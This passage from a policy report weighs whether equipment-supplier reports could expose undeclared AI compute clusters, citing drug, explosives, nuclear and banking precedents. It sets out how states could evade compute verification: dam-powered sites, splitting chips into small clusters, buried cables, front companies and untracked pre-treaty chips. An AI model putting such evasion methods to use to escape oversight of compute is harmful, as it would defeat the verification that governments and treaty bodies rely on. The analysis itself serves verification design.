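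False alarms are cheaper to deal with at home, though. In the earlier example with invented prices, the reports became worthless when only 1 true flag remained among about 200 false ones. A domestic authority could send all 201 addresses a letter demanding proof of what is there. Suppose each letter costs 0.02 units, and 90% of hidden clusters and 5% of innocent sites give an unsatisfactory answer. On average, the authority then spends about 4 units on letters and 11 on inspections and finds clusters worth 18, a small gain of about 3 before the cost of the reporting. Each letter also alerts a guilty owner, who could then move the chips.

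### What drug-sales reports achieved

The United States already requires suppliers of opioids and other controlled drugs to report their sales. Everyone who makes, imports, distributes or dispenses these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). According to the DEA (2019), its sales database, ARCOS, covers drugs from the manufacturer to pharmacies, hospitals and doctors, but not sales to patients. Manufacturers and distributors must also report any order they find suspicious.

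In 2017 opioid overdoses still killed 47,600 Americans. *Drug Control* (2020), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the DEA used data from the reports to support open investigations and find leads for its field offices. But the DEA did little analysis on its own initiative. GAO suggested that it could, for example, have used algorithms to look for unusual numbers of deleted transactions or to compare orders in neighbouring areas.

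The suspicious-order reports were in a worse state. About 1,400 companies had to send them, but the central database, set up in 2008, had reports from only 8, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Most reports went to DEA field offices, which never uploaded them. When the inspectors asked for the reports, the DEA couldn't find them. The sales data also arrived slowly. Some companies reported only monthly or quarterly, and the DEA often waited a year for a complete set.

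GAO official Triana McNeil told Federal News Network that companies may also define a suspicious order in different ways. An authority that asked equipment makers to report "suspicious" transformer orders would have this problem, but could avoid it by asking them to report every delivery of a few types of equipment.

Better data might not have been enough, because the DEA had approved much of the sales growth that the database recorded. The agency sets how much of each controlled drug companies may make, and its oxycodone quota for 2013 was more than four times its 2002 quota. It didn't cut the quota significantly until 2017. From 2013 it also rarely used its strongest power, an order that immediately suspends a company's registration.

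The data also tracked drugs only as far as the pharmacy, where some of the misuse began. Some patients got prescriptions from several doctors, and others used forged ones. Equipment reports would similarly track shipments only as far as the delivery address, before anyone had installed a chip.

The DEA later improved its systems, introducing a platform in February 2021 that shows outliers and regional trends in drug sales. GAO now counts all four of its recommendations as implemented. The platform came 25 years after the launch of OxyContin, the painkiller at the centre of the first wave of abuse.

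In one way, monitoring drug sales was easier than monitoring equipment sales would be. Anyone who handles the drugs has to register, so any order from an unregistered buyer is illegal, whereas nobody needs a licence to buy a transformer. But the DEA had to track far more sales, many of them small, than an authority that tracked only turbines would.

### What explosives reports achieved

Since September 2014, the European Union has required firms that sell certain chemicals used in homemade bombs to report suspicious transactions and significant thefts to a national contact point. According to a European Parliament summary, the current rules also cover online marketplaces and give sellers 24 hours to report a transaction once they consider it suspicious. Sellers may also refuse the sale.

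Such a tip helped the German police arrest a couple in April 2015. According to HeraldNet's *Germany foils suspected Boston-style attack, officials say*, a hardware store employee had told them about a customer who bought three litres of hydrogen peroxide. The couple had given a false name, but the police identified them and put them under surveillance. Officers arrested them after seeing the husband scout an area near the route of a cycling race. DW, the German broadcaster, cites a newspaper report that the police found a pipe bomb, a rifle and ammunition in their flat.

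The results across Europe are harder to judge. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) says member states received more reports after the rules came in, partly because sellers were more aware of the danger. Twelve of the national authorities that sent in assessments, about 70%, said the chemicals had become noticeably less available to the public. But bombers still got hold of them, and attacks with homemade explosives killed at least 195 people in Europe between November 2015 and May 2017.

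Some of the attackers had falsely claimed to be professional users. The restrictions applied only to private individuals, so a company could buy the chemicals whether or not its business needed them. Investigators following up suspicious-transaction reports found several people who had tried to buy through a company. A front company buying chillers would use the same method and be harder to spot, because chiller buyers are normally companies.

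The rules also relied on people to check the records. Some countries let the public buy certain chemicals if the seller registered each sale, but most of these countries had no system for checking the registers. In one country that did check, authorities made more than 250 visits and found violations in over a quarter of them. Enforcement still lagged after the EU replaced the regulation in 2019. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) listed new legislation as still under development in Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania.

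In the German case, the clerk's suspicion was useful because few private customers have a reason to buy so much hydrogen peroxide. The EU rules made such purchases stand out more by pushing hobbyists towards weaker products. By early 2018, people across the EU had applied for fewer than 1,000 licences to buy the restricted chemicals. No government could make chiller purchases stand out in this way, because hospitals can't switch to a weaker kind.

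The comparison is also misleading about speed. One recent bomb plot took about two weeks to prepare, so a report that arrived a month late would have been useless. But a monthly report on clusters would often be early enough, because most take a year or more to build.

### Would reports deter anyone?

Supporters of supplier reporting could argue that its main effect would be to deter companies from building hidden clusters. A company that knows its turbine maker will report the delivery may decide to declare the site, and this effect would not appear in a count of the clusters found.

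In a survey a few years before its report on the data, GAO estimated that over half of drug distributors had set stricter limits on how much their customers could order because of the DEA's enforcement actions or the business climate these may have created. This is evidence that enforcement changes what sellers do, but it doesn't show that reporting alone would. The limits also affect honest pharmacies.

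For a company that plans to hide a cluster, a simple model compares the gain from hiding with the expected fine:

hiding pays if gain > chance of getting caught × fine

With the invented figures above, the chance of getting caught at 10 MW is 70% without supplier reports and 79% with them. The fine needed to remove the profit falls from 1.43 to 1.27 times the gain. The authority could deter the same companies without reports by raising the fine 13%. Reports would matter more for front companies, which may have no assets to pay a fine. But criminals who already use false names and middlemen are also the most likely to buy second-hand equipment or order through a dealer.

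Supplier reports would be more clearly useful once an investigation was under way. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists detect a fairly high share of chip smuggling, about 25% in its median estimate, partly because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier transactions. If investigators found one converted foundry, they could search the reports for other addresses with the same payer. But many suppliers would have kept the same invoices, and a domestic authority could demand them once it had a suspect. Central reports would save time mainly when investigators didn't know which suppliers to ask, or when a dealer had closed and its records were gone.

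Sales staff and engineers might also notice things that an order form leaves out. A technician who starts up chillers at a supposed cold store and sees rows of server racks learns more than utility records could show. The German case shows how useful one such observation can be. But the clerk had to find the purchase strange, and a salesperson with a large order for standard chillers has no reason to be suspicious and could lose a commission by asking questions. The authority could also get most of these tips by giving staff a phone number and protecting them from dismissal if they use it, without requiring every supplier to report every order.

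## Would supplier reports expose a state breaking a treaty?

Under a treaty, unlike in domestic enforcement, the government may be the one hiding the cluster. It can order its utilities, permit offices and manufacturers to leave the site out of their files or describe it as something else. A verifier (a treaty body or a rival state) then has only satellite images, intelligence, and the records of firms that the government doesn't control.

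A supplier's nationality matters much more under a treaty than under domestic rules. If China left a cluster out of its declaration, it would also make sure that the Chinese factory left the cluster's transformers out of its report, so agreement between the two documents would prove almost nothing. The Emirati government, by contrast, can't rewrite a German company's report of turbines shipped to Abu Dhabi.

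Reports from a state's own equipment makers would still help a little, because the government would have to keep more false documents consistent. A factory's reported output has to fit the steel and copper it bought, and inspectors who could question the staff might notice a gap. But they would be looking for a handful of unreported units among the thousands the factory ships.

### Who buys from whom

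Apart from Wood Mackenzie's estimate of American transformer imports, the entries in this table are broad descriptions, not measured shares.

| State | Large gas turbines | Large transformers | What foreign makers could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Builds its own 50 MW model, and larger ones mostly with foreign partners | The world's largest producer, often credited with about 60% of capacity | Little, except parts for the largest turbines |
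| United States | Home of GE Vernova; foreign makers also have factories there | Imports about 80% | Most transformers, few turbines |
| Russia | Used to buy from Siemens and GE, now builds its own | Makes most of its own | Very little since Western makers left |
| India | State-owned BHEL builds them under a GE licence | Makes most of its own and exports some | Some turbine parts |
| Gulf states | Import nearly all, though foreign makers have factories in Saudi Arabia | Import many of the large ones | Most turbines and many transformers |

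China's 50 MW turbine entered commercial service in 2023. Four of them, including a spare, would power the example site, which has 100 MW of IT power, without any foreign company knowing. China also gets most of its electricity from coal and hydropower, using steam and water turbines it builds itself.

The United States is more exposed than China, because so many of its transformers come from abroad. But the exporters are mostly in friendly countries, such as Mexico and South Korea, whose governments might not want to tell a treaty body about deliveries to an American military base. A Chinese verifier would also need the reports less, since American permits, court cases and local newspapers already reveal a lot.

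That leaves the Gulf states as the best candidates. They have money, cheap gas and an interest in AI, and they buy most of their heavy power equipment from companies they don't control.

### The case where a report would be decisive

A supplier report could settle the matter if four things were true:

1. The state buys its large turbines and transformers abroad.
2. The hidden site needs more power than the state can divert from existing power stations.
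3. Only a few companies can supply the equipment, and all of them report.
4. Inspectors can visit the delivery address and follow the equipment if it isn't there.

A small state with 12 GW of generating capacity might want a secret cluster with 1 GW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would draw 1.4 GW, about 12% of the country's capacity. If the state ordered four 400 MW turbines to power it, the maker would report the sale, the treaty body would find no declared power station to match, and inspectors would ask to see the turbines. The state would struggle to give an innocent explanation.

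Each condition can fail, though, and a state that plans to cheat can choose a project for which at least one of them does.

### Power the state already has

The condition that the site needs new power equipment is probably the least likely to hold. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers how the American government might power a single enormous training run. The government could accelerate projects already under way at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, and requisition electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Raising each site from its planned capacity to 7.4 GW would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's. That analysis concerns an open project, but the electricity would be just as available to a secret one. The 100 MW example draws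 less than a fiftieth of 7.4 GW.

China has more than 3,000 GW of generating capacity, so a hidden site drawing 500 MW would use less than 0.02% of it.

A government can also close a factory and use its grid connection. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW, day and night. Like the converted foundry in the domestic examples, the smelter could house AI servers without a new grid connection, but in this case the utility would not disclose the change.

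Even small Gulf states may have this option. Bahrain's aluminium smelter, one of the largest in the world, has its own gas-fired power stations. Traders would notice if it stopped production but might miss a 10% cut. The Gulf also needs enough generating capacity to run air conditioning in August, so much of it stands idle in winter. A cluster could use that spare capacity for part of the year but would have to shut down or compete with households in summer, when a government would most want to avoid power cuts.

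The condition holds best for a small state that wants a very large cluster and has no heavy industry to sacrifice.

### The cluster at the dam

*AI 2040: Plan A* contains the most detailed public model of a state hiding a cluster at an existing power station. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips together, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centers that each side can audit. The scenario also models what would happen if China cheated by hiding a cluster beneath a hydroelectric dam.

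If China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and both its diversion and the US search are competent, the model estimates that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States later finds the cluster. In the branch with the dam, the figure is about 500,000. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 in the scenario, and about half of those do AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing capacity as the secret one.

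Other accounts of the plan give similar shares. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox reports the claim that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that owners could declare. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects to find about 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from their size and power use or from the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. The team calculates that the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

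The AI Futures Project puts the covert project's chance of success at less than 10%. Success requires both staying undetected and progressing fast enough, so the chance of detection can't be worked out from that figure alone. For example, a project with a 60% chance of staying hidden but only a 15% chance of progressing fast enough would have a 9% chance of success. The group says a project of this size seems very likely to be found, but it is less sure of that than of the project's slow progress. It also lists covert projects as a subject for more research, because team members had different intuitions while writing and remain substantially uncertain.

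One reader objected that China might gain from cheating even if its secret project never caught up, because the deal would slow the United States down. If so, a low chance of success would deter cheating less than the scenario suggests, and more states might try to hide clusters, though the clusters would be no harder to find.

What the dam's owner would have to buy depends on the chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 400 MW of IT power if they were as efficient as Abilene's, and about 1,040 MW if they were as efficient as Horinger's. Energy efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so chips two years newer than Abilene's would need only about 160 MW. China's Three Gorges dam, which can generate 22,500 MW, could supply any of these amounts, and so could many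 smaller dams.

The dam would already supply the power, so the builders would need no new turbines. They might not need large transformers either if they connected the halls directly to the generators. For 400 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.2, they would need about 200 transformers of 2.5 MVA, which many Chinese factories make. Cold water from the bottom of the reservoir could replace most of the chillers. Under a worldwide reporting rule, suppliers of turbines and large transformers would probably have nothing to report, and the Chinese factories would report whatever their government wanted.

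Satellites might do better while the builders were removing rock and bringing in equipment, but this could look like the maintenance work and lorry traffic at any dam. The best evidence would probably come from people. Strider, a company that sells intelligence, identified at least 856 organisations involved in China's open AI build-out (*China AI Infrastructure Surge Report*, 2025). A secret project would use far fewer, but it would still need engineers, chip handlers and security staff for years. In a discussion of the scenario, one reader guessed that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, but he was imagining a world that had already dismantled its chip industry.

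### A maker that knew its customer

The reports also have to be true, and a maker can honestly report a false address.

In 2015 a Russian joint venture led by the German company Siemens agreed to sell four large gas turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned firm. Technopromexport said the turbines were for a new power station at Taman, in southern Russia, across the strait from Crimea. Russia had annexed Crimea the year before, and both EU sanctions and the sales contract prohibited supplying the turbines there.

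Reuters reported in 2015 that the turbines would go to Crimea anyway. Siemens delivered them as contracted. In July 2017 it said it had credible information that its customer had modified all four turbines and moved them to Crimea, where they went into two power stations with a combined capacity of about 940 MW. Siemens sued in Moscow and lost, and the EU imposed sanctions on people and companies involved in the transfer.

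Few suppliers will ever know more about a buyer than Siemens did. It had a factory in the country and a contract that named the destination, and the press had warned of the deception. If a treaty had required a supplier report, Siemens would have reported the false destination, Taman.

A verifier with satellite images might still have caught the lie. The report would have given an address for four turbines. Images of Taman would have shown no power station ready to receive them, while crews were openly building two in Crimea. Comparing the report with the images would have revealed the mismatch a year or two before the turbines moved. This only works if somebody checks every reported address, and a more careful state would put up a plausible building at the false address.

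### Makers that don't report

A state that wanted to hide a site would buy its turbines from makers that don't file reports. It might have to pay more or wait longer, but most governments can do either. So even if makers with 90% of the world's turbine production filed reports, a hidden site would not have a 90% chance of appearing in them. It matters more whether any maker outside the scheme can supply the machine.

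The United States, Germany and Japan could require the three makers that dominate the American turbine market to report, but Italy, South Korea and China also have turbine makers. A Gulf state could power the 100 MW example with Chinese machines. If China were a party to the treaty and a partner of the Gulf state, the treaty would depend on China reporting honestly about that state.

A state could also buy an old power station abroad and ship its used turbines home, or do what Technopromexport did.

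### What nuclear exporters report

Nuclear safeguards already include a version of this reporting rule. About 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force with the IAEA, under which they must declare their exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter. Each declaration gives the identity and quantity of the equipment, where the receiving state intends to use it, and the date of export. If the IAEA asks, the importing state must confirm what the exporter declared.

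The declaration contains almost everything that a supplier report on a turbine would. But the government makes it, not the company, so the IAEA depends on the government knowing what its companies sold. More importantly, the declaration covers only items that manufacturers design or prepare especially for nuclear use, such as reactor vessels and centrifuge rotors. Secret nuclear programmes have also bought vacuum pumps, machine tools and strong aluminium alloys, but governments don't have to report these routinely because ordinary industry buys far more of them.

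Transformers, chillers and gas turbines resemble the vacuum pumps in the nuclear system. A report on AI chips would be the equivalent of a centrifuge rotor declaration.

After A. Q. Khan's smuggling network came to light, the IAEA also tried to learn from trade in ordinary goods. It created a unit to study nuclear trade and asked companies, through their governments, to voluntarily share suspicious enquiries. These enquiries can be more informative than completed sales, because a buyer turned down by one company will often ask another.

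### Who gave the first warning?

Iraq before 1991 shows how tracking purchases can miss a major nuclear effort. Western customs and intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was trying to buy nuclear equipment, and in March 1990 British officers at Heathrow seized electrical components that could help trigger a bomb. But the agencies missed Iraq's largest enrichment effort, which used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets. The United States had abandoned the method after the 1940s, so hardly anyone was looking for it. Iraq made many of the parts itself, and European firms supplied large iron pieces for the magnets, reportedly without knowing what they were for.

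Satellite images also did little to expose Iraq's calutron programme. The plant at Tarmiya had no security fence and no visible power supply, according to David Kay, who led some of the inspections. Iraq had brought the power in through buried cables from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away. The Americans bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 war without knowing its purpose. They learned about the calutrons from an Iraqi engineer who defected after the war, and inspectors then photographed lorries carrying the machines away.

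Procurement gave an early warning about Pakistan. In 1978 a British member of parliament asked about sales of inverters to Pakistan by Emerson Electric's British subsidiary. Inverters control the speed of electric motors, and Britain used the same kind in its own enrichment plants, so experts could tell that Pakistan wanted them for enrichment. The member's information reportedly came from a dealer who had lost Pakistan's business. Some inverters had already shipped by the time Britain tightened its export controls.

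Khan led that programme, and his network later sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Suppliers were less help in exposing these sales. A Malaysian factory made thousands of centrifuge parts for a trading company in Dubai and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. American and British intelligence had agents inside the network. In October 2003 the authorities diverted to an Italian port the ship *BBC China*, which was carrying some of the parts to Libya.

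An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz at a Washington press conference in August 2002, but thought that it would make nuclear fuel. Analysts at a private institute then found the site in commercial satellite images and identified it in December as an enrichment plant. Governments may have known earlier. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which their officials said they had watched for years. It is unclear from public accounts whether purchases, images or human sources first led those governments to Fordow.

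| Case | First known warning | What purchases added | What images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | Defector, 1991 | Evidence of other nuclear work, but not this | Movements of equipment after the war |
| Pakistan's centrifuges | Tip from the supply trade, 1978 | The warning itself | Nothing known |
| Khan's sales to Libya | Agents inside the network | Proof, once the authorities had the parts | Little |
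| Natanz | Exile group, 2002 (governments may have known earlier) | Unclear | The plant's purpose |

These cases can't give a success rate, because intelligence agencies keep their methods secret and nobody can list the plants they never found. They do suggest that purchases can reveal a secret programme when the product is distinctive and somebody who understands it has a motive to talk, as with the inverters. In Iraq and Malaysia the goods looked ordinary to the people who made them, as a chiller or transformer for an AI cluster would.

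Purchases can also be misread. In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes and concluded they were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and they were right. The American government cited the tubes in arguing for the 2003 invasion. A treaty body that wrongly accused a state over its turbine purchases might do less damage, but rival governments reading its reports might draw their own conclusions.

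### Getting inside

Inspectors can normally enter an undeclared place with 24 hours' notice if the state has an Additional Protocol in force, but some states have none in force and others stop cooperating. Syria, which has none in force, allowed one visit to Dair Alzour in 2008 and then refused further access. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

Uranium leaves tiny particles that survive cleaning, so nuclear inspectors can find evidence of it after it has been removed. In 2003 the IAEA found enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had renovated before letting inspectors take samples. AI chips leave no such traces. An H100 server holds eight chips and weighs about 130 kilograms, so 5,000 chips come in 625 servers weighing about 80 tonnes, which a few lorries could remove before inspectors arrived.

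The power and cooling equipment would be much harder to remove in a day, so supplier reports would be useful for more than finding the site. If a state claimed that an empty hall was a warehouse, a foreign maker's record of 12 large chillers and a battery system delivered to that address would make the claim hard to believe, as the shipping documents for the barite weakened Syria's story. The record would not prove that the hall had held AI chips, since a bank or a telephone company might need the same equipment.

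### How much would the Gulf case gain?

To see how the conditions combine, take 100 hidden sites in importing states and suppose that satellites and intelligence miss 40 of them. Suppose 40% of those 40 need new foreign turbines or transformers, the makers report 70% of the sales, and in 60% of the reported sales either the address is right or somebody notices that it is wrong. Then reports catch

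40 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 6.7 sites

If only 3% of the missed sites in China need foreign equipment and everything else stays the same, reports catch 0.5 of a site. These figures are invented, and 40% is probably too high, since many of the missed sites will be small or use an existing power station. But they show why a case for reporting that looks strong at first weakens so quickly. Doubling any one of the factors would double the gain, though a treaty can do little about the most important one, whether the state has power to spare.

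For sites built openly in these states, images alone can be enough to follow construction, as the Federation of American Scientists did at Ajman.

### Tracking chips instead

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart assume that the state breaking the agreement is well-resourced. They doubt that a verifier should concentrate on finding data centers, and argue that tracking the chips is more promising, for three reasons.

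Supplier reports may miss a state that breaks a treaty, because it can hide clusters that are big enough to matter. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. If a training run needed 100,000 chips, a state could spread them over 20 such clusters. Some researchers think a state could afford to do this even if it made training 30% more expensive. The US Navy has at least 100 nuclear reactors, each producing between tens and low hundreds of megawatts. A state that can build reactors like these could power a 6 MW cluster without ordering a gas turbine.

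Their next reason is that a treaty would apply to chips, not buildings. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI, so inspecting every medium-sized data center would waste most of the effort. Some of those data centers run classified government networks, and states would resist letting foreigners in.

Thousands of sites could hide a cluster, but few companies make the chips. By one count, a verifier would need to watch fewer than 20 factories.

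Small clusters are an even bigger problem for supplier reports than for satellites, because a 6 MW site can buy everything it needs from stock. Smaller clusters will also become more capable. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so a job that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

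Chip tracking also has weaknesses. China designs and makes some of its own AI chips, so the verifier has the same problem with a Chinese chip factory as with a Chinese transformer factory. However, it can station inspectors in a few chip factories, but not in every transformer factory. Smugglers also get many Nvidia chips into China despite the present controls, although those controls are far weaker than the tracking that Scher and Thiergart propose.

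They conclude that a treaty would probably benefit from monitoring both chips and data center construction, but that watching data centers may be enough for domestic rules, where the opponent is weaker.

Their argument also removes much of the best case for supplier reports. The Gulf states import their turbines, but they also import their AI chips, mostly from American companies. Foreign makers could report power equipment and chips for nearly the same states, and chips are much better evidence of AI work than turbines are. China can make both itself. Supplier reports would add most about a state that imported its turbines and already had untracked chips.

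### If tracking starts late

Any chip sold before tracking begins could be missed. If a verifier located 98.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents, 3 million would still be unaccounted for. Most of these would probably belong to owners with poor records, but the 500,000 in the AI 2040 scenario could be among them.

The state could put its 500,000 chips in one place, as at the dam, or split them into 100 clusters of 5,000. At Abilene's ratio of IT power to chips, each small cluster would need about 4 MW and could fit in an ordinary building. One large cluster would need an existing power station if the state wanted to avoid buying foreign turbines. A foreign turbine maker would therefore have an order to report only if the state had no suitable power station and wanted to keep the chips together.

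A reporting rule that began on the day the treaty took effect would also start too late. In the scenario, the diversion of chips starts a year earlier, and a state planning further ahead might already have its transformers in a warehouse. To cover past sales, exporting states could require their equipment makers to hand over several years of sales records, including deliveries to addresses where nothing was ever built. This one-time request would go to a modest number of companies and would reveal purchases that a permanent rule would miss, made before the buyer knew anyone would look.

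The verifier could also search the power stations directly. If a country had 500 stations large enough to run a hidden cluster, buying images of 10 square kilometres around each would cost between $75,000 and $1.5 million per round at the commercial prices given earlier. Analysts would look for new buildings, fresh excavation, and pipes or cables that lead somewhere other than the grid. A state can bury its cables, as at Tarmiya, but it has to dig a trench first, and older images might show the digging.

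## What does reporting cost, and could the same information be had for less?

A verifier needs only money and analysts to photograph power stations. Supplier reports also require a law that makes companies file them and customers who accept that an official will read their orders. Under a treaty, they also require governments willing to tell the verifier what their companies sold abroad.

### Do existing powers reach the suppliers?

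In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring companies to report their own clusters. The rule would have covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s), or who trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have notified BIS every quarter, listed their plans for the next six months, and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

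BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports and records from "any person", by regulation or subpoena, to administer the Act. This includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Such a study could easily cover makers of turbines and transformers, so a one-off survey of their past sales looks feasible.

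A permanent scheme would have a weaker legal basis. Congress grants this power for a few years at a time (an extension passed in 2018 ran to September 2025), and a court might doubt that a search for undeclared clusters is a study of industry. The Act also forbids officials to disclose the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so an agency would probably need a new law to share the reports with a treaty body.

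Another possible basis is *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 26 August 2026. It covers foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid, including generation turbines, substation transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers and backup generators, but excludes local distribution. The energy secretary can block a purchase, import or installation after finding that the supplier has ties to a "covered foreign entity" and that the deal poses an undue risk, such as sabotage. After such a finding, the secretary can also make owners identify, monitor, disconnect or remove equipment they installed before the order. The order gave the secretary until 24 December 2026 to publish any rules needed.

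These powers are a poor substitute for supplier reports because they apply to the wrong suppliers. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) counts 24 countries whose suppliers the order could affect and notes that, apart from a few such as China, they are not typical suppliers to the power industry. The order would not normally cover a German turbine or a South Korean transformer. It is also unclear whether a private turbine yard that never feeds the grid counts as part of the "bulk-power system".

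The order may still make later reporting cheaper. Pillsbury, a law firm, advises manufacturers, utilities and developers to start mapping their supply chains and installed equipment now. Because of shortages, RAND recommends "reasonable reporting and mapping requirements" for key electrical equipment. If a government built a register of this equipment to protect the grid, an AI authority would pay only for its own searches.

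### What customers would give away

A rival could use a turbine order to guess the customer's plans, and a landowner who heard about the order could charge the customer more for the next plot. Equipment makers already tell investors about some contracts, but they choose which ones.

A central file would also be useful to a saboteur. Large transformers take years to replace, so a list of their addresses and delivery dates would show where an attack would do lasting damage. The more officials can read the file, the harder it is to protect. In the United States 464 agencies can search the reports that banks file on their customers, according to FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that collects them.

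For turbine makers the paperwork would be minor. Some large banks say a report on a suspicious customer takes 21 hours. Even at that rate, GE Vernova would have spent about 600 hours reporting the 29 turbines it shipped in the second quarter of 2026, and a turbine can cost $150 million. A dealer who sells thousands of chillers would spend much more time on reports for each dollar of sales.

Some buyers might also move to makers outside the scheme, as some satellite buyers did after the United States began in 1999 to license exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons. Thales Alenia Space, a European maker, then sold satellites without American parts, which its customers could launch on Chinese rockets. Congress allowed looser rules in 2013. Reporting should drive away fewer customers than licensing did, because a report can't stop a sale. Turbine buyers who leave the queue at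 GE Vernova or Siemens Energy would also give up a delivery slot that is hard to replace, so most honest buyers would probably stay.

### Orders from other countries

Under a reporting treaty, South Korea would tell an international body, perhaps with Chinese staff, which American substations had just received transformers. Germany would report turbine deliveries to Poland or the Gulf. Most of GE Vernova's contracted gas capacity is for customers other than data centers, so most of the reports would describe ordinary power stations, including some that supply military bases or desalination plants.

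Europe and the United States have already had a dispute of this kind over bank data, though they were allies with a shared interest in catching terrorists. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began collecting records of international transfers from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries banks' payment messages. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement to continue it. That July the Parliament accepted a revised version that required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request before SWIFT handed over any data.

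American rules on AI chips have met similar resistance. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned a rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of them. A later draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. The department withdrew that draft too, without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

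The Additional Protocol shows that nuclear exporters accept a duty to declare their sales, but that duty covers goods made especially for nuclear use. Few governments would worry that a report on a centrifuge rotor reveals details of their hospitals or water supply.

### What bank reports show about volume

American banks and other financial firms must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like it might involve a crime. They filed 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which they must report even when nothing looks suspicious.

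The estimated cost of reporting depends on which work is counted. FinCEN estimated that the 4.37 million suspicious activity reports filed in 2022 took 1.98 hours each and cost $327 million in total. A survey of 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, gave a figure of 21.41 hours per report. At that rate, all the reports would have cost about $3.5 billion. FinCEN replied that such large banks were unlikely to represent the rest, and that the survey did not itemise the work in enough detail. Several commenters on the estimate said that FinCEN had left out time spent researching the customer before filing.

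Investigators ignore most of the reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that about 4% of the 640,000 reports it studied from 2017 led to any follow-up. GAO found that investigators accessed about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Banks want to file fewer reports, but GAO is an auditor and has no such interest.

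The reports that investigators do read are useful. The IRS (2026) says that 94% of its criminal cases in fiscal year 2025 involved a search of the filings. The main suspect appeared in at least one filing in 88.6% of the cases it opened, but only 11.7% of cases began with one. So roughly seven in eight cases with a filing on the main suspect started some other way. If equipment reports worked like this, they would mostly help with sites that an authority already suspected.

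John Court told Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that penalties for missed reports push banks to file too many (*Testimony of John Court*, 2026). An equipment rule could avoid this by covering every delivery above a set size, so that suppliers wouldn't have to judge what is suspicious, as banks do.

Such a threshold would need regular revision, though. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports was set in 1972. If it had risen with inflation, it would have reached $72,880 in 2023, and the number of reports would have been at least 90% lower. A fixed threshold in megawatts would instead let more computing capacity go unreported over time. If chips keep becoming 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year, a site just under 10 MW could hold about ten times as much computing capacity after five years.

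### Six substitutes

Chip sales and location records are the most direct substitute, because a rule on AI clusters is about chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can count them and install cameras, or a server can check their location remotely. In the second method, the server sends a chip a challenge that can be answered only with that chip's secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 km of the server. Anyone who extracts the key can fake the reply, so the chips need protection against tampering, and older chips would need an extra processor.

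Sales records alone are much weaker. Epoch AI estimates that authorities and reporters detect between about 10% and 80% of smuggling. The Commerce Department has so far taken a lighter approach with sellers. Its 2025 guidance gives them warning signs and recommended checks, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

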